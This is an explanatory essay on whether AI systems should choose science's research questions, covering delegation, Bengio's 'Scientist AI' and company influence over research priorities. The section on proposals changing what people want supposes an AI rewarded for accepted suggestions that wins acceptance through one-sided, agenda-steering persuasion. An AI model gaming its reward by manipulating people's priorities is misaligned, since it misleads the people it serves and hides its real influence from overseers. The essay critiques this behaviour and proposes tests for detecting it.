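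This question is harder to answer when people reject a better proposal. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human judgement can be biased or captured by narrow interests. They think self-government and an independent check on AI are worth this risk. A patient with a neglected disease could reasonably disagree, especially if she had no say in the decision.

### The case for delegation

In a May 2026 paper, Bisht and colleagues argue that today's AI agents aren't built for autonomous discovery, but they want future ones to be. They write that an autonomous AI scientist must be able to tell which questions are worth pursuing without explicit instruction. One reason is that there are too few experts to judge all the possibilities. Another is that careers in science reward small, safe steps, so few researchers take on risky problems that may need many years of work. An AI wouldn't be under the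 same pressure to publish quickly.

An AI could also consult far more people than a funder normally can. Interviewing 100,000 patients for 20 minutes each takes more than 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of work for one person. Many copies of an AI could hold the conversations in a week, then ask the patients whether the AI's summary was fair. This might uncover problems that researchers have overlooked because the people affected don't write papers or sit on panels.

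Bisht and colleagues suggest teaching AI systems to choose problems by training them on public peer reviews. They especially want reviews of research proposals, because the reviewers judged each idea before anyone knew the results. The researchers recognise that developers would first have to deal with consent, privacy and copyright.

This training could undermine the case for delegation. If reviewers prefer safe projects, an AI trained on their reviews may also select them, but faster and on a larger scale. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute says that a predictive model captures only a small part of scientific practice, and that the history of science includes injustices that affect who gets to do science and whose questions go unanswered. Interviews would be a better source on neglected problems than reviews,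 though the AI would still need some way to weigh one group's problems against another's.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains why accuracy can't settle who should choose the questions. He treats an AI as an agent that acts for "principals", who may include the company that built it, its users and other people it affects. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully open to inspection, yet serve one group to the detriment of the rest. He therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. If an AI knew exactly what heart patients and astronomers each wanted, it would still need a rule for dividing research money between them.

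A society that let several competing AI systems set its agenda might not get much variety either. Bisht and colleagues compared ten research hypotheses from a single model with ten from ten different models. The effective number of distinct hypotheses rose only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

### An AI that only answers questions

An AI could investigate whatever people ask without having goals of its own, a middle ground between setting the agenda and carrying out narrow tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories that might explain the available data. Another would use these theories to answer questions, giving probabilities when the evidence was uncertain. Its developers would train it to explain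 the world rather than to act in it or please its users.

This design leaves the main questions to people, but a large question usually has to be broken into smaller ones. Say the residents of a town ask why so many of them are ill. The AI can recommend one of two tests. The first would show which of two equally likely diseases they have, and would provide one bit of information. The second would show whether the town's well is contaminated. The AI estimates a 10% chance of contamination, so this test would provide only about 0.47 bits. An AI that maximised information gain would recommend the first test. The residents might prefer the second because, if the well were contaminated, they could close it the same afternoon.

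To take account of this, the AI would need to know what the residents could do with each answer and how much they would value the result. Choosing sub-questions therefore still requires a judgement about what matters. This is less dangerous than letting an AI choose its own subjects, since every test has to bear on something people asked. But within a question as broad as how to improve a country's health, the AI could still favour new drugs over cleaner air, or one group of patients over another.

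People could limit this by asking the AI to list the possible tests with their costs and likely uses, then choosing for themselves. That would work for the town but not for an investigation with thousands of steps. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI make many routine choices under standards that people have set, so someone would have to decide which choices are routine. An operator could also connect the AI to a laboratory and automatically run every test it recommends. The combined system would then pursue a goal, even though the AI itself had none.

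### When proposals change what people want

An AI that only makes suggestions can also influence what people care about. When it raises a question nobody had thought of, it activates what Golman and Loewenstein call a latent question. This is often welcome, as when teachers raise new questions for their students. Kitcher's deliberators, too, are supposed to change their minds as they learn.

If developers reward the AI for suggestions that people accept, it can succeed either by finding questions that matter to people or by persuading them that its questions matter. Suppose 60% of people would support a study after a balanced discussion of the alternatives, but 80% would support it if the AI listed it first and made a one-sided case for it. The reward favours the one-sided case, and the higher acceptance rate makes the AI look better at understanding people.

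Forecasts can also fulfil themselves, much as a judge trained on citations could raise the citations of the topics it favoured. If publicity for a forecast is enough to persuade people, the AI will be right whichever topic it names, so a funder can't use its accuracy to decide which one to support.

Heidari and Mohseni recommend that researchers interpret their results before consulting an AI, because seeing the AI's interpretation first anchors their own. They cite a study of radiologists reading mammograms, and other research in which AI assistance made people's ideas more alike. This is only indirect evidence about people's interests, because a radiologist who follows an AI's suggestion changes her judgement of an image without changing what she cares about.

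Funders could test more directly whether AI proposals steer people's priorities. They could ask a panel to write down its priorities before seeing any AI proposals, then show different proposals to randomly chosen groups of members. If each group came to prefer whatever its proposals emphasised, the funder would know that the AI was steering people as well as informing them.

### Who chooses now

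People at the companies that build the most capable AI systems say they are still in charge. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

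These are the company's own figures, and the amount of text an agent writes about planning is a poor measure of its influence, because one sentence recommending an experiment can determine what a team does for a month. Better evidence would be how often researchers adopt or reject an agent's suggestions about what to study. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it says the system would work under human supervision.

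Even if people make every important decision, they may be a small group with interests of their own. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* observes that AI companies sell AI to accountants without doing accounting themselves, but have started doing their own science. Their leaders talk about the love of discovery. The Economist adds prestige and profit as motives, and thinks the main one is probably that science helps the companies improve their models.

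That last motive affects which problems they choose. Unsolved mathematics problems are especially useful for training because a computer can check a formal proof and reward the model for a correct one. A computer can't check an answer about loneliness or the causes of a war in the same way. PowerPlay favoured tasks it could solve and verify quickly, and a company may come to prefer similar tasks for commercial reasons. The results can still be valuable to others. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, is developing treatments for cancer and for heart and immune conditions, where profit and medical need partly coincide.

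Kitcher expected market pressure to pull research towards what rich and powerful people want, and thought that anyone committed to well-ordered science should resist this trend strenuously. Manuela Fernández Pinto's *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* (2015) argues that his ideal is of limited use as a guide because it doesn't account enough for how commercial science now works. A funder can change its rules after a public consultation, but a company spending its own money can ignore the result.

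Heidari and Mohseni admit that their recommendations aren't enough, because AI companies aren't bound by the scientific community's norms in the same way. They also warn that a few companies' design choices could make some questions easier to pursue than others, even for scientists who work elsewhere. In their view, open or publicly governed models for science would keep that influence accountable to the scientific community. Building them would be expensive, and only a few of the richest companies can now afford to build a leading language model. Without open or publicly governed models, a public body could set its own priorities but would still depend on those companies for some of the tools to pursue them.
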